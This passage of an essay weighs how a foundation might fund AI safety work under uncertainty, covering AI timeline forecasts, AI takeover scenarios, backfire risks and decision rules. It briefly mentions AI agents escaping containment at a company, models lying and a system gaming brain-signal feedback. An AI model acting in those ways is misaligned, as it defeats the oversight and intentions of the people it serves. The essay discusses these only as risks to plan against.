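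The essay's answer is to distinguish assumptions that are merely comfortable from things that any successful plan needs to go right. If every plausible route to safe AI needs reliable tests, it makes sense to work on tests even when the rest of the route looks doubtful. This is a good rule, but it requires an honest judgement about what is indispensable.

The danger grows with each extra assumption. In the drone dialogue, Amber suggests assuming that everything Coral has told her is false, since otherwise she can't win. Coral replies that someone might do this once in a lifetime, for a single unlikely assumption, but that doing it repeatedly is madness. Suppose a plan works only if AI progress slows, governments pass a strict law and the leading companies cooperate, and that each has a 30% chance given the ones before it. The chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%, so to be worth choosing,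 the plan would need about 37 times the leverage of one that works regardless. A plan that relied on only one of the assumptions would need about three times the leverage. People who plan as if such assumptions were true may also stop noticing evidence about their actual situation.

*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* (2026) shows how to plan for a good outcome while still considering it unlikely. Its author expects the AI race to end in disaster but has planted avocado trees, which take about a decade to bear fruit. The author also sold shares in OpenAI, reasoning that they will be worthless in most futures where anyone is alive to spend the money in 2040. The chance of survival still affects how much it makes sense to invest in a future in which people survive.

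The essay also distinguishes preparing for an outcome from changing its probability. A hiker can carry an umbrella in case it rains, or move the hike to a drier day. The regulation campaign can draft a bill that suits the appetite for regulation it expects, or try to increase that appetite. An estimate that takes the probabilities as given leaves out the effect of the second kind of action, so the board has to add it separately.

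### What kind of world a rescue saves

The value of preventing a catastrophe also depends on which worlds are prone to it. *Which World Gets Saved*, by the economist Philip Trammell, compares an asteroid with a nuclear war. An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful civilisation as a violent one, but a nuclear war is more likely if people are incorrigibly violent. So someone who prevents a civilisation-ending war has probably saved a more violent world than someone who deflects an asteroid.

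Suppose there is a 70% chance that people can become lastingly peaceful, which would make the future worth 100, and a 30% chance that they can't, which would make it worth 20. Preventing extinction by asteroid saves a future worth (0.7 × 100) + (0.3 × 20) = 76 on average. Now suppose the chance of a civilisation-ending war is 2% in the peaceful case and 20% in the violent one. If such a war was coming, the probability that people are incorrigibly violent is

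(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 81%.

The future saved is then worth about 35, less than half as much. Its value could even be negative if a violent future would be worse than no future, and Trammell accepts that in this extreme case the risk of war would be a consolation.

That extreme case is a poor basis for action because it leaves out the billions of people the war would kill and assumes that human nature is fixed. Readers objected that behaviour varies with circumstances and that many catastrophes would be accidents, which are much weaker evidence of a violent future. One reader who often used Trammell's reasoning was unsure whether it had ever produced a useful conclusion.

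It still has a practical use. Another reader considered measures against bioterrorism. If they ever stop an attack that would have killed everyone, some people are evidently able and willing to try, and somebody may try again with a different technology. General defences would then be worth more than a defence against one technique. Likewise, if the foundation's safety test ever stops a company from releasing a catastrophic model, the company must have been close to releasing it. Other companies may well be as careless, so the foundation should prefer continued testing to a test that works once.

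### When transformative AI might arrive

For the engineer and the foundation, the most important scenarios concern timing. Timelines are probability estimates of when AI will have a stated transformative capability or effect. Published timelines differ by decades.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The project later reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

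Other forecasters expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predictions) in 2047. On 26 July, the forecasting website Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

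In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord gives 2038 as his median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
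| Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Superforecasters | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |

Some of this range comes from forecasting different milestones, since AI could replace programmers long before it matches the best professionals in every office job. But the forecasters also disagree about the pace of progress. All these forecasts came out before METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, so some of the medians would probably be earlier today. The Forecasting Research Institute had already said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

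Ord thinks people shouldn't choose a side in this dispute. Well-informed experts disagree, so anyone who is confident about a narrow range of years must assume that nearly all the others are wrong. Many of the experts are also very uncertain themselves. Kokotajlo is famous for short timelines, but when Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He considered 2028 the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

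Ord is right that a median leaves out most of what planners need to know. But a broad distribution can still lean heavily towards early or late dates. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, while Ord gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. A board that gave the two forecasts equal weight, and set aside the difference in their definitions, would put the chance of transformative AI by about 2030 at roughly 35%, which is too high to ignore.

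One reader objected that Ord's threshold combines events that could come years apart. For example, AI might double the pace of technology well before it could take over the world. Ord accepts that his definition is vague, but says he wants a deadline for having an impact, which a precise milestone such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs wouldn't provide. The board can address this by asking what AI would have to do to make each project useless. A test designed for today's models might be useless after one change in how companies build AI, while work on a treaty could stay useful for much longer.

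Ord warns governments against two mistakes. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date is convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't, just because experts think it could also erupt later. The other is to wait until the uncertainty goes away, because by then only crude emergency measures will be left. In a July 2026 interview, Ord said the town should have an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case it doesn't.

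### Whether early scenarios give more leverage

People often argue that anyone worried about AI should plan for advanced AI to arrive soon, because the danger would then be greater and fewer others would have had time to help. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill, examines this argument. It considers scenarios in which AI might have fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Much like *Beyond Existential Risk*, it divides the value of acting in each scenario into the gain from making AI takeover less likely and the gain from improving the future if there is no takeover.

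The gain from making takeover less likely is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without takeover, but the usual argument covers only the first factor. Forethought agrees that early arrival probably leaves more risk to remove, but argues that the world saved would be worth less. If AI research becomes automatic in 2027, progress will probably then be very fast, and a small group could seize power before anyone has prepared. A later date gives institutions more time. But it also makes China more likely to lead, which Taylor and MacAskill think would raise the chance that a handful of people end up controlling everything, and it leaves more years in which a war or an engineered pandemic could happen first.

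To compare the three dates, they assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible one. They then multiply the probabilities of four things such a future needs. Each probability is conditional on there being no AI takeover and on the needs in the rows above being met.

| | 2027 (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2035 (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2045 (Taylor / MacAskill) |
|---|---|---|---|
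| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can make deals with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

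On these numbers the future is worth roughly 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. (Forethought prints 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 product, but her four figures multiply to 0.157. The 2035 future is therefore about 75% better than the 2045 one on her estimates, not 93%.)

The board can now combine value with probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it puts a 15% chance on the 2027 scenario and 35% on the 2035 one. A cut in takeover risk is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in 2035, and 2035 is 35/15 = 2.33 times as likely. Work aimed at 2027 therefore has to cut the risk by

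2.33 × 1.3 ≈ 3 to 2.33 × 1.5 ≈ 3.5

times as much as work aimed at 2035. If the recent acceleration persuaded the board to swap the two probabilities, the 2027 work would need to achieve only about 0.6 times as much. The probabilities matter more here than Forethought's estimate of value, which can't by itself settle which date to work on.

That estimate is also fragile. Taylor and MacAskill describe many of the inputs as "illegible guesses", and say that on a different day, or with a slightly different model, they could easily have found the 2027 future the most valuable. In Taylor's figures for 2035, lowering the chance that people with good enough values have power from 65% to 50% would alone remove the advantage over 2027. Her values for the 2027 and 2035 futures also differ from MacAskill's by about fourfold or more, though both rank 2035 first. The model counts only near-perfect futures,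 so a merely good one adds nothing. Its more durable point is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the rest of the future is likely to go well.

Forethought gives researchers and funders different advice about AI takeover. It suggests that researchers and policy specialists who already know the field, and can start immediately, focus on scenarios in which AI comes soon. Skilled people would then be scarcer than money, because there wouldn't be time to train new ones. It suggests that funders plan for dates closer to 2035, since new organisations need time to grow before they can use large sums well. Slower progress might also give funders a longer period in which to pay for research by trustworthy AI systems. Savings and staff can grow in the meantime. If resources grew by 10–25% a year, the rate Forethought cites for the effective altruism community's past growth, they would be roughly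 two to six times as large after eight years.

This advice fits a donor with billions better than it fits the foundation. Forethought worries that nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, but $100 million is small enough that the board might find good projects for much of it now. The 2027 scenario is also much closer than it was when the note appeared in January. Work aimed at it now has to produce results within about a year, which rules out a safety test that takes three years to develop.

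For people who want to make the future better if there is no takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for dates such as 2045. Humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover by then, so improvements are less likely to be wasted. A reason to plan for earlier dates is that people in AI safety now have unusually close links with the leading companies and could lose that access if governments or Chinese companies took the lead.

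The leverage of early dates also depends on how dangerous one thinks they are. Suppose someone gives humanity a 50% chance of avoiding takeover if automation comes in 2027 and a 98% chance if it comes in 2045. They should expect the same small improvement in the odds to raise the chance of avoiding takeover about 13 times as much in 2027 as in 2045. Someone who instead gives a 1% chance in 2027 and a 50% chance in 2045 should expect it to raise that chance about 25 times as much in 2045 as in 2027. The first person should therefore work on 2027 and the second on 2045, even though both believe that early arrival is more dangerous.

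### Projects that take years to pay off

Some of the best projects can't help if transformative AI arrives soon. Ord's examples include founding a research field, building an organisation and writing a book. After *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he thought there was no time to write another because it would need about five years to have much effect. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

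If AI would make a slow project worthless, and has a probability *p* of arriving first, the project needs to be

1/(1 − *p*)

times as good as one that pays off at once. With Ord's 20%, that is 1.25 times. Greenblatt, the safety researcher, wrote in reply to *Broad Timelines* that he put about a 50% chance on the full automation of AI research within five years. If that would make the book useless, it would have to be twice as good as the alternative.

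The simple formula overrates slow projects if leverage is higher when AI comes early. Suppose the immediate project does three times as much good in the early scenario as in the late one. With a 20% chance of early arrival, its expected value is (0.2 × 3) + (0.8 × 1) = 1.4, so to match it the book must do 1.4/0.8 = 1.75 times as much good as the immediate project in the late scenario. With a 50% chance, the book must do four times as much. Ord recognises that work done now may have extra value because the field is still neglected, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of being late.

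Even a fourfold advantage is possible. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord estimates that this has had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. But he chose a success as his example, and most new organisations never grow like that. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. The July interview included a similar argument, that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but this hardly matters if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact.

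Greenblatt still thinks most people should focus on short timelines. He argues that it is easier to plan for a world much like today's, and that work for early scenarios usually remains useful if AI comes later, whereas work for late scenarios is less useful if AI comes early. A team that builds tests for next year's models can go on to build tests for later ones. This is a good reason to favour early work when two projects otherwise look equal, but a weaker argument against projects that need years of preparation, because a research field that nobody starts until 2032 won't be ready in 2035. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that much of the effort should go into improving the future rather than preventing takeover, and that such work has more leverage on long timelines, though he doesn't currently accept either claim.

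Ord believes governments pay far too little attention to early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may be planning too heavily around it. He thinks individuals can specialise, some in the next two years and others in the 2030s, as long as somebody covers each plausible period. The engineer could therefore commit to one scenario without believing it will happen. If almost everyone in her field is preparing for 2027, a good project for 2035 may be more useful than another for 2027.

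## Acting when an intervention might do harm

A project that arrives in time can still make matters worse. A researcher who works out how an AI model plans its answers may help others catch it lying, but a company could use the same knowledge to build a model that plans better. *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a short online post, cites four earlier warnings about this kind of research. It also raises a concern about training AI on people's brain signals, because a system might learn to trigger the signal directly instead of doing what the person wants. The post proposes that anyone who scores projects on importance, tractability and neglectedness should also score the chance that a project backfires. It offers no evidence that harm has occurred, but the extra score is a good idea because a project that could do a lot of good on an important problem can often do a lot of damage too.

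### How safety work can backfire

Useful research may not reduce risk overall if it also brings advanced AI closer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. Suppose a discovery lowers the risk by half a point but lets companies build superintelligence six months sooner. On McAleese's figures, losing six months of alignment research raises the risk by half a point, so the discovery has no net effect on the risk. His figures are rough and four years old, and the field has grown since, so losing a month of research may now raise the risk by more.

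Slowing AI development also carries risks. McAleese points out that a well-behaved superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, so delay leaves them exposed for longer. On his reasoning, a year's delay is worthwhile only if those other dangers add less than about one percentage point of risk in that year. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural threats add only about one in a million a year, but engineered viruses and other new technologies could add far more. A pause may also create a hardware overhang, in which computer chips keep improving while AI development waits, and AI then advances very suddenly when the pause ends.

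A pause by one company can also hand the lead to a more careless one. Suppose the leading company's AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pause would give the company time to cut that to 9%. Its closest rival's AI has a 15% chance. The pause then raises the overall risk of catastrophe if it has more than a one-in-six chance of putting the rival in front.

Advocacy can fail in a similar way. Suppose a campaign would raise the chance of a good safety law from 20% to 30%, but if it makes safety look like one party's cause, the other party will block any law. The campaign lowers the overall chance of a law if this backlash is more than one-third likely. Trials of messages about AI risk don't show how likely the backlash is, because they measure how readers respond, not how opponents respond.

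### Whether safety makes the eventual failure larger

Some philosophers argue that the problem goes deeper than a few badly chosen projects. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, whose subtitle is "A Climb to Armageddon?", imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher and so fall further, which makes it kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has the same form:

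1. AI will suffer a serious safety failure at some point. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

These premises imply that we shouldn't make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle about which premise to reject. Their argument doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

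The first premise is the weakest. If the chance of disaster stays at 10% every year, disaster is certain in the long run. But if it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that disaster ever happens is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that fast. The people who write the rules and the code are fallible, and near-perfect safety requires a precision that causing damage does not. Even if safety keeps up with danger on average, a brief lapse could be enough to cause disaster. These are good reasons to expect slow progress, but they don't show that failure is certain.

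If AI is not certain to fail eventually, the case for safety measures depends on how likely failure is and how much harm it would do. Suppose AI without safety measures would fail early and do 10 units of harm, while a failure after those measures would do 100. The measures are worthwhile if they leave less than a 10% chance that AI ever fails. If they leave a 50% chance, the expected harm is 50 units, compared with 10 without them, so it would be better not to take them.

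The second premise treats the size of the first failure as a guide to how bad the overall outcome will be. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Anyone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first attack will then be on the larger town. They reply that AI is less clear-cut, since an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one, and AI that seems safe might attract investment that brings the worst disaster sooner. Both could happen, but people can also learn from failures that kill nobody, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which showed that a leading company couldn't contain its agents.

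The third premise is true of only some safety measures. It holds for a monitoring method that persuades a company to release a more powerful model, but not for a test that makes a company cancel a release, because AI is then less powerful than it would have been. Given the climber's example, the foundation's board should still find out, before it pays for a safety test, whether a bad result would stop a release or whether companies would use a good result mainly to reassure investors.

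### How fragile a small benefit is

Suppose an act does one unit of good with probability *p* and one unit of harm otherwise. Its expected value is

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

If *p* is 0.55, the act is worth 0.1 units, and if *p* is 0.50, it is worth nothing. If the evidence only shows that *p* lies between 0.40 and 0.65, the value could be anything from −0.2 to +0.3. Such a range is realistic for contested proposals. *A note against the maximality rule* uses 0.45 to 0.65 as an example of the range of probabilities a rational person might assign to an AI pause reducing existential risk.

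The act needs a better chance of success if its possible harm is larger than its possible benefit. When the harm would be *h* times as large, the act breaks even at

*p* = *h*/(1 + *h*).

An act that could do three times as much harm as good therefore needs a 75% chance of going well.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness about whether an action's total consequences are good or bad on balance. In simple cluelessness, there is no more reason to expect the unknown effects to be good than bad, so they plausibly cancel out. For example, if the engineer moves a meeting by ten minutes, she may change who meets whom and eventually who is born. Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A pause gives researchers more time but may change who leads AI development, and the board can't dismiss either effect as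 random.

One response is to keep the whole range of probabilities instead of settling on a middle figure. Philosophers call these imprecise probabilities, and often combine them with the maximality rule, under which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value at every point in the range. With *p* between 0.40 and 0.65, the act is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, but the two aren't equally good either. If they were, adding a guaranteed benefit of 0.1 units to the act would make it better. Instead, the range of expected values moves to between −0.1 and +0.4, which still includes zero, so neither option is better.

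The maximality rule can be very sensitive to small changes. If *p* lies between 0.51 and 0.99, the rule favours acting. If the lower limit drops to 0.49, it no longer does, although most of the range still strongly favours acting. Magnus Vinding, in an essay that shared second prize in a recent competition, suggests measuring how strongly the range favours an option. One version of his measure divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Compared with doing nothing, an act with *p* between 0.40 and 0.65 scores 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, while one with *p* between 0.49 and 0.99, which clearly has a stronger case, scores 0.48/0.5 = 0.96. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, doubts that anyone can locate the ends of the range well enough to calculate such a score.

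### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that nobody trying to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times, can justify preferring any action to any other. He relies on three premises:

1. To prefer A to B on these grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
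2. If our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our picture is that coarse, because we can describe many possible consequences only vaguely and have never thought of others.

Under ordinary uncertainty, such as the roll of a die, we can list the possible outcomes, but nobody can list all the futures that might follow from research into controlling AI. The research may prevent a takeover, but it may also speed up AI, make companies complacent or draw researchers away from something better. It could also affect wars, the settlement of space and matters that nobody has yet considered. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, proposes an "unawareness-inclusive" expected value, which covers every plausible way of valuing these vaguely understood outcomes. If some of these valuations favour one action and others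 favour another, he thinks we should suspend judgement about which is better.

Doing nothing also has consequences that nobody can add up, so the conclusion is not a case for caution. DiGiovanni accepts that honesty, compassion and other values still matter and can guide people.

DiGiovanni argues against assuming that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out, because discoveries can give us reason to expect more of one than the other. For example, someone in the past who didn't know about the danger of misaligned AI might have wanted to build superintelligence quickly to prevent other catastrophes. Learning about misalignment would have given them a strong reason to reconsider, and there may be more discoveries like it.

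Others reply that our judgement only has to be slightly better than chance, so the act is worth doing even if *p* is 0.51. DiGiovanni says there is no direct evidence that our judgements about the whole future meet even this standard, and that the possibilities we think of may be a biased sample, such as the ones we find interesting.

His argument also seems to rule out too much, since people never foresee all the consequences of everyday choices. He says the difference is one of degree, because in familiar matters people understand how things work and have often succeeded before. This is a fair answer, but it is hard to say how much understanding and experience is enough. An engineer who designs a test for next year's models has some experience, though less than a doctor has.

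In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) to look for flaws in the argument. Its competition attracted 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett report that the three judges, including DiGiovanni, did not significantly change their minds.

In his winning paper, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Elliott Thornley argues that at least some preferences are justified even with imprecise values. Suppose there are two plausible ways to value the future. Act A is worth +10 on the first and −10 on the second, B is worth −10 and +10, and C is worth −1 on both. Neither A nor B beats C on both valuations, but tossing a coin to choose between A and B does, because its expected value is 0 on each. Preferring the coin toss to C is therefore justified. Clifton thought the argument neat but of limited practical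 help. It can favour an act that is the best option on one view and terrible on another, and he doubts that people can tell which acts it rules out.

Another prize-winning essay defends a form of bracketing, which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. This version considers each person separately. DiGiovanni praised the essay but doubts that the method would settle many decisions, because even a donation to a malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

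Someone who justifies a grant by its effects over millions of years still has no conclusive reply to the argument. It has much less force against someone who wants to protect people alive today, because they have fewer consequences to add up and can check some of them. That narrower aim also weakens the case for prioritising AI over other problems. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* estimated that, counting only the next few generations, reducing existential risk was likely no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health work. The board could accept that estimate and still fund AI safety.

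### Two corrections for error

The board can reduce some mistakes without solving cluelessness. If it compares many uncertain estimates and funds the project with the highest, that estimate will tend to be too high. Suppose ten projects are each really worth 1 unit, and the board's estimates have a typical error of 2. The highest estimate will average about 4. This effect, called the optimiser's curse, arises even if each estimate is unbiased.

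The correction is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would expect of a similar project before studying this one. If both follow a bell curve,

corrected value = (prior mean/prior variance + estimate/error variance) ÷ (1/prior variance + 1/error variance).

Suppose the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the board estimates a project's value at 9 with an error of 2. The variances are the squares of 1 and 2, so the corrected value is

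(1/1 + 9/4) ÷ (1/1 + 1/4) = 2.6.

A less exciting project with an estimate of 4 and an error of only 0.5 has a corrected value of 3.4, so the board should prefer it.

The correction can also make an intervention that looked beneficial look harmful. If interventions of a certain kind usually do harm, and their effects have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of +2 with a standard error of 2 falls to −0.4.

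80,000 Hours' *Expected value* warns that faulty models and missing factors can make explicit estimates far too optimistic, which is a good reason to adjust them downwards. But the adjustment may be too large if it assumes that projects' results follow a bell curve. In fields where a few projects achieve most of the results, a very high estimate is more likely to be right than a bell curve implies.

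The unilateralist's curse affects decisions that any one of several people can take alone. Suppose five research groups each discover how to remove the safeguards from a widely used AI model, and publishing the method would do harm. Each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging publication as good. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

With 20 groups it is 88%, although no group has become any more careless.

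If the five groups agree to publish only when a majority is in favour, the chance of a mistake falls to about 0.9%. Letting any one group veto publication would be safer still in this case. But if publishing would do good and each group has a 10% chance of thinking otherwise, at least one group would veto it 41% of the time.

Voting helps less if the groups make the same mistake because they have read the same papers or share a funder. Deferring to others can also be wrong when they have an interest in silence. If only one engineer wants to report a safety failure, for example, the others may be keeping quiet to protect their jobs. An engineer who is alone in wanting to publish a dangerous method should still ask why everyone else has held back.

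### Four rules applied to the same options

Suppose the foundation can pay for a safety test, a stockpile of protective equipment against pandemics, or a campaign for one company to pause. The results depend on whether the company's rivals would follow a pause or race ahead, and each is 50% likely. The numbers are units of good compared with doing nothing.

| Option | Rivals follow | Rivals race | Expected value | Risk-averse score | Greatest regret |
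|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause campaign | +20 | −10 | 5 | −2.5 | 13 |
| Safety test | +8 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Protective equipment | +3 | +3 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The campaign has the highest expected value, but it also has a 50% chance of doing harm. Which option has the highest expected value depends heavily on the chance that rivals follow. The campaign is best if that chance is above about 45%, the test is best between 37.5% and 45%, and the equipment is best below that. If the board only knows that the chance is between 40% and 65%, the maximality rule eliminates the equipment and doing nothing, but leaves both the campaign and the test as acceptable options.

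80,000 Hours defends expected value as a theoretical ideal, partly because repeatedly choosing the option with the highest expected value should produce the most value over time. That defence is weaker for a one-off choice. 80,000 Hours doesn't recommend calculating expected value for every decision, and it generally opposes harmful work even if its calculated expected value is positive.

Someone who is averse to making no difference, or to making things worse, has a reason to prefer the equipment, because it helps in both cases. The risk-averse score in the table starts with the worst result and adds the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. For the campaign, that is −10 + 0.5² × 30 = −2.5. Squaring is only one way to give bad results more weight.

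Rethink Priorities distinguishes this from aversion to the worst states of the world, which makes work against catastrophes look better. Aversion to making no difference tends to favour projects with a reliable effect, such as helping people who are certain to exist. A third attitude, aversion to ambiguity, penalises options whose probabilities are poorly known. If the board took the chance that rivals follow to be between 40% and 65%, and judged each option by its lowest expected value in that range, it would choose the test. The lowest value is 3.2 units for the test, 3 for the equipment and 2 for the campaign.

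Aversion to futility can prevent a group from doing something that would probably succeed. Suppose 1,000 donors can each fund a different project with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a breakthrough. Each donor might refuse because the money will almost certainly be wasted, even though funding all the projects would give a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough.

Following the rule can also mean choosing an option that is worse for the world. Greaves and her co-authors showed this in 2022 with an example like the following. A fair coin decides whether the world is worth 10 or 0 if nobody acts. Act A adds 10 either way, making the world worth 20 or 10. Act B adds nothing in the better case and 21 in the worse one, making the world worth 10 or 21. Both acts give a 50% chance of 10, but the other 50% is a chance of 20 under A and 21 under B. B therefore stochastically dominates A, and anyone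 who cares only about how good the world is should choose B. Someone averse to making no difference may choose A, because A is sure to help.

The safety test is the best choice if the aim is to minimise the greatest regret. Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. The test produces 12 units less than the campaign if rivals follow and 3 less than the equipment if they race, so its greatest regret is 12, slightly below the campaign's 13. This rule doesn't require probabilities, which is useful when nobody can agree on them, but it gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one.

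Minimax regret can also change its recommendation when an option that it rejects is added. Suppose the board could also promote a risky treaty worth +40 if rivals follow and −36 if they race. The treaty's greatest regret is 39, so the rule rejects it. But the treaty's possible gain raises the test's greatest regret to 32 and the campaign's to only 20, so the rule now recommends the campaign. It seems odd for an option the board won't choose to change which of the others is best.

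Comparing options in pairs avoids this, and Clifton has suggested exploring it in further work on imprecise values. If the chance that rivals follow is between 40% and 65%, the campaign's expected value is at most 1.2 units lower than the test's and at most 4.3 units higher, so the campaign has the smaller maximum regret. But Aldred and Tremlett quote his warning that the rule is cyclic. It can favour A over B, B over C and C over A, which leaves no best choice.

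A board looking for robust options would reject the campaign and keep the test and the equipment, since neither does harm in either case. It could then choose the test for its larger possible benefit, although the test's expected value is one unit lower than the campaign's. Robust options may also be too modest if the danger is severe, because measures strong enough to remove it will often carry risks of their own. DiGiovanni would add that an option is robust only against the possibilities the board has thought of.

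The test is a sensible choice for a foundation that can't narrow the 40–65% range, because it is best or close to best under most of these rules and the board would learn something from building it. If better evidence put the chance that rivals follow at 60%, the campaign would be worth 8 units against 4.8 for the test, and the foundation would find it hard to justify avoiding the campaign on the possible results alone.

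### Doubts about tiny probabilities

Maximising expected value can also mean taking a gamble that will almost certainly fail, which philosophers call fanaticism. Rethink Priorities discusses a case known as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger claims to have magical powers and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for your wallet today. However small a chance you give the story, handing over the wallet has the highest expected value if the promised reward is large enough.

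Expected value can give alarming answers even when the probabilities aren't tiny. 80,000 Hours imagines a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world's future and a 49% chance of destroying the world. Taking the bet once raises expected value by 2%. Taking it ten times raises expected value by about 22%, but leaves only about a 0.12% chance that the world still exists. 80,000 Hours says it wouldn't take the bet even once, but adds that the alternatives to expected value also lead to paradoxes.

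Ignoring very small probabilities is a poor solution, because people can divide almost any substantial risk into parts small enough to ignore. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Christian Tarsney proposes a more careful rule, which requires people to reject an option only if another stochastically dominates it. This rule alone would permit too much, but we are also very uncertain about how good the rest of the universe is. When this uncertainty is added to each option's possible results, many ordinary gambles with high expected value come to dominate the safer alternatives, while gambles that depend on minute probabilities remain optional.

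A drawback of this approach is that the right choice in a life-or-death situation can depend on how uncertain we are about beings in distant galaxies whom we will never affect. *Exceeding Expectations* accepts this and argues that it is less strange than it sounds. Many people will still find it hard to believe that the engineer should consider her views on alien life before choosing a job.

Most AI safety work is unlike Pascal's mugging, because an engineer with a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe herself can be contributing to a joint effort with a substantial chance of success. The mugger's promise remains implausible however many people give him money. Doubts about acting on tiny probabilities apply more strongly to a project that would almost certainly fail even with everyone's support.

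### Todd's eleven priorities

Todd tries to avoid relying on contested positions. He looks for work that is helpful, or at least roughly neutral, from many perspectives. He then looks for what is most neglected relative to its possible benefit, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. He ends up with eleven priorities, each with a possible drawback.

| Priority | What could go wrong or remains in dispute |
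|---|---|
| Speed up research on aligning and controlling AI | Results may also make AI more capable |
| Reveal what AI can do, through outside tests and tracking of computing power | Published results may show rivals what is possible |
| Agree red lines and emergency plans, including an off-switch | Whoever holds the switch gains power over others |
| Prepare for an international slowdown | A badly enforced slowdown may favour those who cheat |
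| Keep a balance of power and work towards a treaty to share AI's benefits | More countries with advanced AI may mean more racing |
| Protect AI companies' models from theft | Secure models may also concentrate power |
| Prevent engineered pandemics | Little dispute about most defences, apart from cost |
| Prepare for questions such as digital minds and space governance | Early rules may settle the wrong answers |
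| Prepare to use AI for all this work | The AI may be untrustworthy or speed up progress |
| Inform the public and train more people | New attention may attract people who want to race |
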